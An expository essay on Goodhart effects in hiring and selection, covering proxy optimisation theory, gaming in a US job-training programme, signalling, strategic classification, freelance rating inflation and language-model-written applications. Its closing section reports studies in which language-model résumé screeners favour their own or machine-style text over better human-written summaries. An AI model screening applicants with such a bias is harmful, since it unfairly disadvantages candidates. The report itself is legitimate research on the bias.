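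Maximising speed can reduce fit even when the objective doesn't penalise fit. This happens only if achieving fit uses resources that could instead increase speed, and the optimiser has enough control to move those resources. If careful assessment required no resources, maximising speed would give no reason to reduce it.

Neth's example of happiness and beauty works equally well with speed x and fit y. The value of a state is x + y, neither can go below zero, and feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The table shows what happens when a firm starts at (3, 3) and maximises speed, using up its spare resources before reducing fit.

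| Speed | Fit | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Things improve at first because the firm had some slack. After that, each unit of fit the firm gives up adds less speed than the one before, from 0.42 for the first unit to 0.08 for the last. A firm that looked only at speed would see it rise at every step.

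A firm starting at (2, 2), with a total value of 4, can raise speed to 4 before it has to reduce fit, which brings the total to 6. It then follows the same path down to a total of 4.25, losing most of its improvement.

### When the fall does more harm than good

A proxy can be good even if maximising it drives some features to their minimum. In Neth's example, feasible states satisfy x + y ≤ 5 and value is x + 2y. Maximising y as the proxy also maximises value, because each extra unit of y displaces at most one unit of x and is worth twice as much. Speed may play the role of y for an employer hiring people to shovel snow tonight.

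Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition that guarantees harm, and proposed *compactness*. If the lower bounds on features are ignored, the states that satisfy the cost constraint and are worth at least a given amount must form a closed and bounded set, whatever that amount is. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction either violates the cost constraint or lowers the state's value below that amount. They prove that this condition holds if and only if every proxy that omits a feature can do unlimited harm, provided that the lower bound of some omitted feature is low enough.

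Neth objects that the theorem depends heavily on this proviso. Compactness holds in the example of speed and fit, but the firm that started at (2, 2) still ended up better off, because fit could not fall below zero. The theorem implies that maximising speed would be disastrous if fit could fall far enough, which doesn't help an employer whose worst possible hire is useless rather than harmful.

He also objects that compactness excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we rescale the total value of speed and fit to run from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness now fails, yet maximising speed still takes the firm from (3, 3) to the same inferior corner. So the condition excludes some cases where harm occurs, as well as failing to guarantee harm when it is met.

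Neth replaces it with two conditions that compare particular states:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every affordable state with the highest value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then falls short of the best achievable result.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends in a worse state than the present one.

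Minimal Balance holds for both of our firms, since the best state includes some fit. Actual Balance holds only for the firm at (3, 3), because every state with zero fit is worse than its present one. An employer can roughly check for Actual Balance without numbers by asking whether the firm would be worse off than it is today if it filled every post as fast as possible and ignored fit. Many firms that already hire with some care would be worse off, but a firm that currently leaves posts empty for a year might not be.

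Both conditions describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there. Neth acknowledges that the model leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour, and that other events may keep a feature from reaching its minimum. For example, if a firm's managers insist on meeting every candidate, optimising for time-to-fill may never get beyond the second row of the table.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding the omitted features constant removes the problem, because any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the example, a firm at (3, 3) that kept fit at 3 would stop at 6.58, just below the maximum of 6.64. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. Neth replies that both remedies require people to know about features they left out because they couldn't measure them. A rule about referees protects part of fit, but the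 recruiter can still cut back on the rest.

### What happened in job-training agencies

To test these ideas, researchers must be able to observe the goal as well as the proxy. They could do so with the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), an American programme of the 1980s and 1990s in which more than 600 local centres trained disadvantaged people or helped them look for work. Officials judged the centres by trainees' employment and hourly wages on leaving, and by their employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks later. Centres that did well received extra funds.

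The programme's goal was to raise trainees' long-term earnings and employment. The measures omitted what trainees would have earned without help. A centre got full credit for a trainee who left for a well-paid job, even if she would have found that job on her own. A trainee who went on to further study looked like a failure, although the study might have raised her later earnings considerably.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used an experiment at 16 centres that randomly let some accepted applicants into the programme and excluded others for 18 months. Comparing the two sets shows how much the programme raised earnings on average, but not how much any individual gained, so the researchers sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, age and recent work. They checked whether groups that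 scored well on the official measures also gained more from the programme.

Higher scores on the official measures mostly did not go with larger gains for participants. Heckman and colleagues estimated 32 relationships between the two, covering four measures, two outcomes, two time periods and both sexes. By a count of their results, 20 were negative. Groups of women whose average wage on leaving was a dollar an hour higher gained about $580 less over 18 months. The strongest relationship explained only 12% of the variation between groups, and it too was negative. Employment measures for men did better. Where men's employment rate after 13 weeks was ten percentage points higher, their earnings gain over 30 months was about $1,870 larger.

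These figures are better evidence that the measures were nearly useless than that they were perverse. Only seven of the 32 relationships were significant at the 10% level, three positive and four negative, and chance alone would produce about three significant results. The gains of small groups are also hard to estimate precisely, which would make even a good measure look weaker. Still, a reward based on such a measure depends largely on luck. Measuring trainees 13 weeks after they left, rather than on the day they left, usually made the relationship weaker. A firm that tries to fix a time-to-fill target by checking whether new staff are still there after three months may also find that the delay is too short.

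Of six earlier studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed, four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. One of the four looked at Job Corps, a training programme for young people, and found no systematic difference in real gains between centres that had ranked high for three years running and centres that had ranked low. The study most favourable to the official measures looked at a scheme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. It found that better measured performance went with larger earnings gains, perhaps because similar people received the same training for a single occupation, so there was less for the measures to leave out.

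#### Choosing easy clients

Critics of JTPA worried most about *cream skimming*, or admitting people who would probably find work anyway. It did occur, and *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) reports that caseworkers favoured applicants who were likely to find jobs, even though they claimed to discount the performance standards. However, people's own choices and their not knowing about the programme explained more of the differences in participation between demographic groups than caseworkers' decisions did.

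Cream skimming had little effect on the programme's overall results. If training does not change how people rank by earnings, women between the 20th and 90th percentiles each gained about $800 over 18 months, so giving a place to a woman near the top of that range instead of one near the bottom barely changed the total gain. Women below the 20th percentile earned nothing with or without the programme, so cream skimming might even have raised the total slightly. But the woman who was passed over still lost the $800, and a government may particularly want to help her. Barnow and Smith observe in their 2004 survey of these programmes that rewarding service to people who are hard to place is relatively straightforward, since officials need only record who the participants are.

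#### Choosing dates

Centres also had some freedom over when a trainee officially joined and left. According to Heckman and colleagues, some centres enrolled people only after they had found a job, which guaranteed a successful placement. Others kept jobless trainees in dead-end job clubs, or released them when it would least damage the centre's record for the accounting year.

A centre can improve its results by choosing when to release trainees, without helping any of them find work. Suppose it earns an award if at least 60% of the people it releases in a year have jobs. If it has released 100 people and 70 are working, it can release 16 jobless trainees and still qualify, with 70 out of 116. Those 16 won't count against it next year. A centre with 50 out of 100 working and no chance of reaching 60% has a reason to release all its jobless trainees this year, since it will miss the award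 anyway.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, investigated whether strategic reporting was just harmless bookkeeping or also used up resources, such as staff time, that centres could have spent on training. They found that strategic reporting had a negative effect on the programme's true goal. The effect may be small, however, and the finding does not show that gaming does more harm than poorly chosen measures.

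#### Choosing the wrong help

Changes in the help clients receive could do more serious harm. Heckman and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for two groups of clients and two services.

| Client group | Service | Real gain | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Classroom training | 100 | 20 |
| A | Job-search help | 40 | 40 |
| B | Classroom training | 30 | 10 |
| B | Job-search help | 40 | 40 |

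Staff who cared only about real gains would send group A to the classroom and give group B job-search help, for a combined gain of 140. Staff who cared only about the measure would give both groups job-search help, and the gain would fall to 80. As in the recruiter example, resources would move to the service whose results appear in time to be measured. A comparison of groups like the one Heckman and colleagues made would not detect the loss, because both groups would have the same gain and the same score once they received the same service. Their experiment therefore cannot measure how large this harm was.

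Comparing groups' scores with their gains would also miss a benefit that all trainees shared equally. If the standards made staff work harder and raised every trainee's earnings by $100, the relationship between scores and gains would not change. Heckman and colleagues knew of only one study of such an effect in a programme of this kind. That study, from Britain, found that performance incentives raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones. Barnow and Smith concluded from the wider evidence that these incentive systems had not increased the average gain from training but had led to cream skimming and strategic reporting.

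#### Poor from the start, or spoiled?

Wages on leaving may have been a poor measure of what training achieved even before officials attached rewards to them. *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) turns the before-and-after comparison needed to detect a Goodhart effect into a formal test. An earlier version, *A General Test of Gaming* (Courty and Marschke, 2004), reports evidence from a public organisation consistent with the link between measure and goal weakening once the measure came into force. So there was probably some Goodhart effect, but the measures also omitted a great deal from the start.

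Courty describes a cycle in which the federal agency set measures, local managers learned to game them, and the agency discovered the gaming and rewrote the measures, which sometimes made new gaming possible.

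## Applicants who adapt to the score

Once their funding depended on results, job-training centres changed when they released trainees. Job applicants have just as much reason to respond to whatever an employer looks at. Their responses don't always spoil a measure, and in the first case economists studied, the responses are what make it informative.

### Signals that cost something

An employer can't observe ability directly, so she pays applicants according to what she expects of people with their credentials. Applicants then decide whether a credential is worth acquiring. Spence (1973) argued in *Job Market Signaling* that a credential can separate able applicants from less able ones only if acquiring it is less of a burden for the able, counting time and effort as well as fees.

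Suppose an able bookkeeper is worth $4,000 more to an employer than a less able one. Employers believe that applicants with a certain certificate are able, so they pay them a premium of $4,000, although the certificate teaches nothing useful. Getting it costs able applicants $2,000 and less able ones $6,000, because the less able have to study for much longer. An able applicant gains $2,000 by getting it and a less able one would lose $2,000, so only the able get it. Employers find that certificate holders are better and keep paying the premium. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming. Without the premium, nobody would get the certificate, and employers could learn nothing from it.

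Suppose that coaching cuts the cost of the certificate to 1 for able applicants and 3 for less able ones. At a premium of 4, everyone gains by obtaining it, so everyone does, and employers learn nothing from it. Once employers notice, the premium falls to 3.2, which is how much more an average applicant is worth than a less able one. The less able still pay 3 to get 3.2, because employers assume that anyone without a certificate is less able. After costs, the able end up 2.2 above the wage for a less able applicant, and the less able end up 0.2 above it. If the certificate didn't exist, employers would pay everyone the average wage, which is 3.2 above it.

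The loss of information is smaller if fewer applicants are able. If only half were able, a certificate that everyone held would earn a premium of 2, which is less than the 3 it costs the less able, so some of them would stop getting it. The market would settle with about a third of the less able holding certificates and a premium of 3. An employer could still learn something from the certificate, but a quarter of the people who had it would be less able.

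Employers could also demand a certificate that takes twice as much work, which would bring the costs back to 2 and 6. Spence points out that raising a requirement that already separates the two groups uses up resources without improving the sorting. In his own example, with two groups of equal size, any requirement that separates them leaves even the able worse off than if nobody had signalled. A signal is less informative when anyone can send it with little effort, as when a language model can write a cover letter for anybody. For the same reason, market designers sometimes make people give something up to show interest in an employer or a partner.

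### A published rule as a game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) describes selection as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. The Contestant sees the rule and changes his features if he would gain more from acceptance than he would lose by making the change. Because the Jury moves first, it can account for this response when it chooses the rule.

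For example, suppose applicants can do a bookkeeping job if they would score above 60 on a test without cramming. Cramming adds nothing to real skill, but every applicant is willing to cram for up to 10 extra points to get the job. If the employer publishes a pass mark of 60, applicants who would have scored between 50 and 60 cram to reach it, and she accepts people who can't do the job. If she publishes a pass mark of 70, only applicants who would have scored above 60 find it worth reaching, so she accepts exactly those who can do the job. However, the good bookkeepers who would have scored between 60 and 70 must now cram to pass.

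Hardt and colleagues show that, for a natural class of costs, the Jury can get very close to its best possible result even if it knows the true quality of only a sample of people. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

The adjusted pass mark also depends on every applicant having the same cost per point. Suppose some applicants have tutors, so each point costs them only 0.5 and they are willing to add up to 20. With a pass mark of 70, tutored applicants who started above 50 get in. Raising it to 80 keeps out the unqualified tutored applicants, but untutored applicants then need to start above 70, so no single pass mark is right for both groups.

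Noise in the test may discourage cramming. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which random error removes the incentive to manipulate in two groups at once. In the bookkeeping case, suppose luck on the day has a standard deviation of 10 points. An extra point then raises an applicant's chance of passing by at most 4 percentage points. That gain is worth 0.4, which is too little to make cramming worthwhile even for tutored applicants, so the employer can return to a pass mark of 60. But she will misjudge more applicants because of the noise, and one whose real level is 65 will fail about 31% of the time.

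### Effort that improves the applicant

Some preparation does make people better at the job. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), ask when an evaluation rule can get people to improve instead of gaming the rule. In their model, a person divides effort among several activities, and each activity raises one or more of the features the evaluator observes.

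Suppose the employer scores a test and a set of accounts that applicants prepare at home. An hour of real practice adds 3 points to each score. An hour spent memorising leaked answers adds 5 points to the test only, and an hour spent copying someone else's accounts adds 5 points to the accounts only. If the employer counts only the test, applicants will memorise answers. If she gives the two equal weight, an hour of practice raises the average by 3 points and an hour of either kind of gaming raises it by 2.5, so applicants will practise. They will do the same for any weight on the test between 40% and 60%.

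If an hour of practice added only 2 points to each feature, no weights would encourage practice. An applicant could split the hour between memorising and copying and gain 2.5 points on both, which is better however the employer weights them. In general, a rule can encourage improvement only if the same effort spent on gaming wouldn't produce better results on every feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any reasonable rule can encourage a given kind of effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

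The employer doesn't have to stop all the gaming. If applicants prepared the accounts under supervision, so that copying added only 2 points an hour, practice would again be the best choice as long as the test counted for less than 40%. She wouldn't need to find out who had leaked the answers.

Testing people more than once can also help, because skill lasts longer than most tricks. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes an extension by Harris and colleagues in which improvements carry over to later rounds but gaming doesn't. This lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of desirable behaviour. For example, an hour of practice that adds 2 points to each of three tests adds more points overall than an hour of memorising that adds 5 points to one of them. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) reports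 simulations of repeated selection in which a strategy of never gaming did better than a random mix of gaming and improvement.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models applicants who can respond to a pass mark by gaming it, which takes little effort but may fail, or by improving, which takes more effort but is certain to work. Applicants just below the pass mark choose to game. Those further below choose to improve if improvement is easy enough, but if it is very hard, any applicant who responds does so by gaming. Moving the pass mark changes which people game but doesn't alter this pattern, so an employer who wants less gaming would do better to make improvement easier, perhaps by publishing practice materials.

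### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

If every applicant gained the same ten points from cramming, the employer could subtract ten and lose no information. She loses information when some applicants can game the score more easily than others, as with the tutored and untutored ones. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do without any incentive, and in their ability to game. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about who is good at gaming and less about natural actions.

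In a simplified version, an applicant's score is *x = q + kβg*, where *q* is her quality, which is also her score without gaming, and *g* is her gaming ability. The employer gives each point of score a weight of *β* when estimating quality, and the applicant gains *k* for each unit of estimated quality. An extra point is therefore worth *kβ* to her, and she games in proportion. Quality and gaming ability are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1.

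The best weight for predicting quality from such scores is 1/(1 + *k*²*β*²). An employer who keeps updating her weight to fit the latest data will settle where this equals the *β* that applicants are already responding to. When *k* is 1, she settles at a weight of 0.68, and the scores account for 68% of the variation in quality. The table also shows the results for higher stakes, and what she could achieve by announcing a weight in advance and keeping to it.

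| Stakes (*k*) | Weight that fits the data | Variation in quality explained | Best weight to commit to | Variation in quality explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 68% | 0.59 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.42 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.28 | 38% |

The employer does better by committing to give the score less weight than the data seem to justify, because applicants then have less reason to game it and their scores become more accurate. Frankel and Kartik prove a general version of this result in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). The gain in the table is only three or four percentage points, and the commitment is difficult to keep. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.74. If the employer switches to 0.74, next year's applicants will expect her to do so again and will game the score more.

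An employer might commit herself by publishing a fixed marking scheme, or by giving the decision to a panel that must follow one. That won't help much if hundreds of other firms use the same test, since applicants will still prepare for those firms. *Muddled Information* describes a related problem, in which showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing ones. For example, if landlords also began asking for the bookkeeping score, it could become less informative to the employer.

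*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) finds that making a test harder, but not impossible, to game can increase gaming. This happens when scores determine pay and most of the variation in scores already comes from gaming. Employers trust the improved test more, so they pay more for each point, and this outweighs the added difficulty of gaming it. When scores only rank people for a fixed number of places, the same change always reduces gaming on average. A firm with one bookkeeping vacancy at a set salary is closer to the ranking case than a firm that sets salaries by test score.

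### Keeping the rule secret

An employer might try to prevent gaming by keeping her selection rule secret. Applicants will still guess the rule from rumours or from friends who were hired, and she won't know what they have guessed. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that small differences between the real rule and the one people imagine can cause very large errors.

In the earlier example with a pass mark of 70, before any tutors or noise, suppose the employer keeps the mark secret and applicants believe it is 68. Those who would have scored between 58 and 68 cram until they reach 68, and those already between 68 and 70 see no need to cram. All of them fail, so the employer loses every qualified applicant between 60 and 70 because of a two-point error. If applicants had guessed 72, the employer would have lost only the qualified people between 60 and 62, who would have thought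 the mark was out of reach.

Secrecy also favours applicants with friends at the firm, and applicants who don't know what the employer values can't work on improving it. A secret rule rules out the commitment strategy, since a promise to give a score little weight reduces gaming only if applicants know about the promise. Secrecy may still make sense when most of what applicants could do to prepare is gaming, but the employer can't assume that they will respond to a secret rule as if they knew it.

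### Ratings in an online labour market

Online labour markets provide an unusually long record of a score that everyone knows is important. Employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming or data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) found that the average rating in one large market rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Over the same period, the share of completed jobs that received exactly five stars rose from 33% to 85%. They also found that ratings rose in the four other online marketplaces for which they had data.

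To check whether higher ratings reflected better work, Filippas and colleagues compared public ratings with other evidence of what employers thought. In 2013 the platform began asking employers privately whether they would hire the same person again, and promised not to show the answers to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", yet fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said "definitely not", 28.4% gave four stars or more in public. From June 2014 employers gave private scores from 0 to 10, and over the following months these scores fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose.

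The private scores cover a short period, so the researchers also used employers' written reviews. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. Judging by the text, the average rating should have risen from 3.96 to 4.25 between 2006 and 2016, but it reached 4.86. By this estimate, about 68% of the increase was inflation, meaning that employers gave more stars without being more satisfied. Training the program on a later period gave 57%, and comparing identical sentences from 2008 and 2015 gave 52%. In a later draft, Filippas and colleagues (2020) report that work that employers called "terrible" received an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If praise in the reviews also became more generous over time, these estimates of inflation are all too low.

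#### Why employers lowered their standards

The people who adapted here were mostly the raters. Filippas and colleagues attributed most of the rating inflation to employers' reluctance to harm the person they were rating. Freelancers could also influence ratings, and 20% of employers in a platform survey had felt pressure to be more positive. *Harvesting Ratings* describes another method, in which low-quality sellers temporarily cut their prices to collect good reviews.

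In their model, an employer who received bad work still gives a good rating if *b ≤ c*Δ*w*. Here *b* is her benefit from telling the truth, Δ*w* is the pay a bad rating would cost the freelancer, and *c* is the share of that loss she bears herself through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. So the more pay a bad rating would cost freelancers, the fewer honest bad ratings they receive.

Filippas and colleagues also argue that rating inflation reinforces itself, because a bad rating does more damage once bad ratings become rare. In their basic model, however, the damage shrinks as inflation spreads. Suppose half of freelancers do good work 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. If all employers are honest, a good rating implies an expected output of 0.68 and a bad one 0.32, a difference of 0.36. If nearly all employers give good ratings regardless of the work, a good rating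 implies only 0.50 while a bad one still implies 0.32, so the difference falls to 0.18. Lying therefore becomes less tempting as it spreads. This fits the way ratings rose quickly and then levelled off, but not a growing fear of doing harm. The 2020 draft adds a version in which employers always report disastrous work honestly, and shows that this can change how the damage varies with inflation.

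A more direct test came in March 2015, when the platform started showing each freelancer's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new scores, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which. Private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written reviews barely changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the text grew by about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. This is a small effect, but the gap was still widening month by month. The 2019 paper calculates that at that rate the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years, though this projection extends far beyond the little more than a year for which the trend was observed.

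Freelancers couldn't identify individual raters, so fear of retaliation is an unlikely explanation, and Filippas and colleagues favour guilt. They also suggest that freelancers may have begun telling employers how much the private scores now mattered. Either way, employers rated less candidly once the scores started to affect freelancers' prospects. This resembles Frankel and Kartik's result about high stakes, although the cause was lenient raters rather than differences in freelancers' ability to game the scores.

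#### What the ratings were still worth

Because the scale stops at five stars, employers cannot adjust for the rise in ratings as they could if every rating had gone up by half a star. Once 85% of jobs receive the maximum, no adjustment can separate the excellent freelancers from the adequate ones. Filippas and colleagues estimated that differences between freelancers explained 68% of the variation in ratings within each quarter in 2007, but only 30% in 2016. The rest was noise to a future employer. The calculation assumes that freelancers' abilities were as spread out in 2016 as in 2007. If they had become more alike, the share would have fallen even with honest ratings.

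This is fairly good evidence of a Goodhart effect, because the same measure became less informative over time and the private scores began to inflate just when they began to have consequences. The researchers did not measure whether employers hired worse people. Employers could still read the reviews, which were harder to find but had inflated less.

Biased ratings can also remain useful when there are many of them. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions buyers could identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy. But clients can learn little about a freelancer from three five-star ratings when most jobs on the platform get five stars.

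## Job applications written with language models

A freelancer with few ratings could once stand out by writing a proposal that showed she had read the job description carefully. Careless applicants were unlikely to take the time. Language models such as ChatGPT then let applicants produce tailored proposals with almost no effort. If Spence was right, employers should now learn less from such proposals. The change was abrupt enough for economists to compare the market before and after.

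### What employers paid for a tailored proposal

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses records from Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short remote jobs. An employer posts a task, each applicant submits a written proposal and a price, and the employer picks one applicant or nobody. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. The study splits the data into periods before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 the platform added its own tool, which wrote a proposal at the click of a button.

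To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model mark each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had understood its goal, and four were about general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. Marks on the job-specific questions counted double, but a proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same applicant got zero on those questions. The total ran from 0 to 18.

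Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting their price by $25.67. In the period from late March 2024, it improved them only as much as a $14.85 cut.

Employers had good reason to pay less for tailored proposals. In the earlier period, applicants whose proposals scored three points higher for tailoring were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the score did not predict this outcome. Inflated ratings are an unlikely explanation, because the time an applicant had spent on the proposal still predicted five-star work about as well as before. But employers can't see how long an applicant spent, and among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring.

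The average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5. The spread of scores also grew, so proposals did not become more alike on this measure. Proposals written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9. A high score had once suggested a minute or two of careful reading, but it could now also result from a single click in the tool.

This is an adversarial Goodhart effect. Employers had not raised the stakes, but gaming had become cheaper.

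### The market without written signals

These records can't show whether employers ended up hiring worse freelancers, or how much worse. Galdin and Silbert therefore modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT. In their model, applicants differ in ability and in what it costs them to do the job. As in Spence's model, able applicants find it easier to write a good proposal, and employers weigh the ability they infer from it against the price. Galdin and Silbert estimated each applicant's ability and costs from the applicant's choice of price and effort. Proposals had an estimated correlation of 0.55 with ability, while reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

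They then simulated the same market with no written signal. Employers hired applicants from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse once employers had to choose mainly on price. The average winning price fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker hires and left employers no worse off. Freelancers' total gains from the market fell by 4%.

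The value that employers put on tailoring comes from their actual choices, but the 19% and 14% are results of the simulation. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites the 19% as though it had happened on Freelancer.com. The simulation probably overstates the harm from losing the signal, because it removes the signal completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave it some weight. It also holds everything else fixed, including the number of applicants, which in reality doubled.

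### A tool that only some applicants had

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the launch of Freelancer.com's own writing tool. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. The version revised in November 2026 covers 5.8 million applications over eight months of 2023. The paper measures how well a cover letter was tailored to a job by how many distinctive words it shared with the job description.

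Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. People who had previously written generic letters gained most, which narrowed the gap between them and the careful writers. Access may also have brought applicants about 5% more callbacks (private conversations with the employer), but this result did not hold in the researchers' checks.

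After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the platform's tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so applicants who tailored their letters without the tool also got less credit for it. Employers who had hired on the platform in the previous three months reacted more strongly than other employers.

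As employers paid less attention to letters, they gave reputation 22% more weight when deciding whom to contact. This disadvantages newcomers, who have no reputation yet. It also makes employers more dependent on ratings, which had become much less informative on the platform that Filippas and colleagues studied.

Cui and colleagues found no change in prices or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed task. This only partly conflicts with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which prices fell but employers filled almost as many jobs as before. Cui and colleagues may not have seen a fall in prices because they followed the market for only a few months after the launch. They also had no measure of ability, so they could have missed a shift towards weaker freelancers.

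### Writing help that did not disappoint employers

The best evidence that writing help can be harmless comes from an experiment run in 2021, before ChatGPT, and reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025). Among 480,948 people joining an online labour market, a random half got software that underlined errors in their résumés and suggested clearer wording, but did not generate text from scratch. Employers hired the assisted jobseekers 8% more often and at 10% higher wages.

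In the working paper, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) (Wiles then published as van Inwegen) found no sign that the software misled employers into hiring people who then disappointed them. Employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of ten for the assisted group and 8.835 for the others. If good writing had mainly been a signal of ability, the assisted group should have received lower ratings. The researchers prefer the "clarity view", in which better writing helps an employer see what an applicant can do.

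The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the additional hires were 0.2 standard deviations worse. That seems optimistic, because an 8% increase means that additional hires made up only about 7% of the assisted group's hires. If each had been rated a full point lower than the others, the group's average would have dropped by about 0.07, which is small enough to stay within the confidence interval of 8.74 to 8.94. The experiment makes it unlikely that employers were badly deceived, but some of the additional hires could have been noticeably worse.

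Language models can make job applications clearer while also making them a weaker signal of effort. Correcting a résumé's grammar makes its facts, such as four years of keeping accounts for three shops, easier to find. But a tailored letter no longer shows that the applicant took the trouble to read the advertisement if a model generated it.

Suppose our employer judges bookkeepers by the facts in their applications and by how well they have tailored them. Quality has a variance of 1, and each source shows quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, also with a variance of 1. Together the two sources explain 67% of the variation in quality. If tailoring no longer indicates quality, the facts alone explain only 50%. But if the same software also halves the variance of her error in reading the facts, they explain 67%, and any larger reduction would make her judgements more accurate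 than before. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright reach a similar conclusion in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), using a more general model in which giving applicants generative AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes.

The 2021 experiment also gave writing help to only some of the people competing for jobs, and employers had no particular reason to distrust a well-written résumé. The experiment could not measure how much of the assisted jobseekers' gains came at other applicants' expense. When every applicant has the help, it no longer gives anyone an advantage over the others, and the only remaining benefit is clearer writing.

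Later field experiments with language models found less benefit for applicants. *Labor market signals* describes two in which the models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvements were in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued a good human-written letter more.

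### Screeners that favour machine-written text

Many employers now also use language models to read applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether these models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the original for the same candidate and chose the stronger.

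The larger models chose their own summaries far more often than human-written ones. After adjusting for features such as length and tone, Xu and colleagues put the bias at 67% to 82%. The bias is the rate at which a model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the human one. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The models tended to prefer their own summaries even where human judges thought the human one was better.

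Comparisons between models gave mixed results. GPT-4o, for example, chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. Much of the bias may therefore be a general preference for a polished machine style.

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on applicants. Each pool contained two résumés from each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the screener. The screener then picked four of the ten résumés. Those with its own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with the human-written one, depending on the occupation.

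Telling the screener to ignore who wrote the text cut the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Meta's LLaMA 3.3. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to between 23% and 30%. This remedy may be less effective than it sounds, because adding two models that chose at random would halve any preference of the third, including a sound preference for better applicants.

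Pagan and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 with newer models and complete applications. It used 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Half the candidates for each job were a strong fit and half a moderate one. Eleven language models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, and nine of these models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The study produced 414,000 scores.

When the screeners saw only the letters, those written with the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above the average, and those written with the least favoured scored 0.53 below it. Letters from small models that applicants could run free on their own laptops scored lowest. When the screeners also saw the CV, the largest average advantage shrank to 0.12 points. On the CVs alone, strong candidates scored 2.25 points more than moderate ones, so qualifications mattered far more than the choice of writing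 tool. Even so, in the worst combination of tools, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones.

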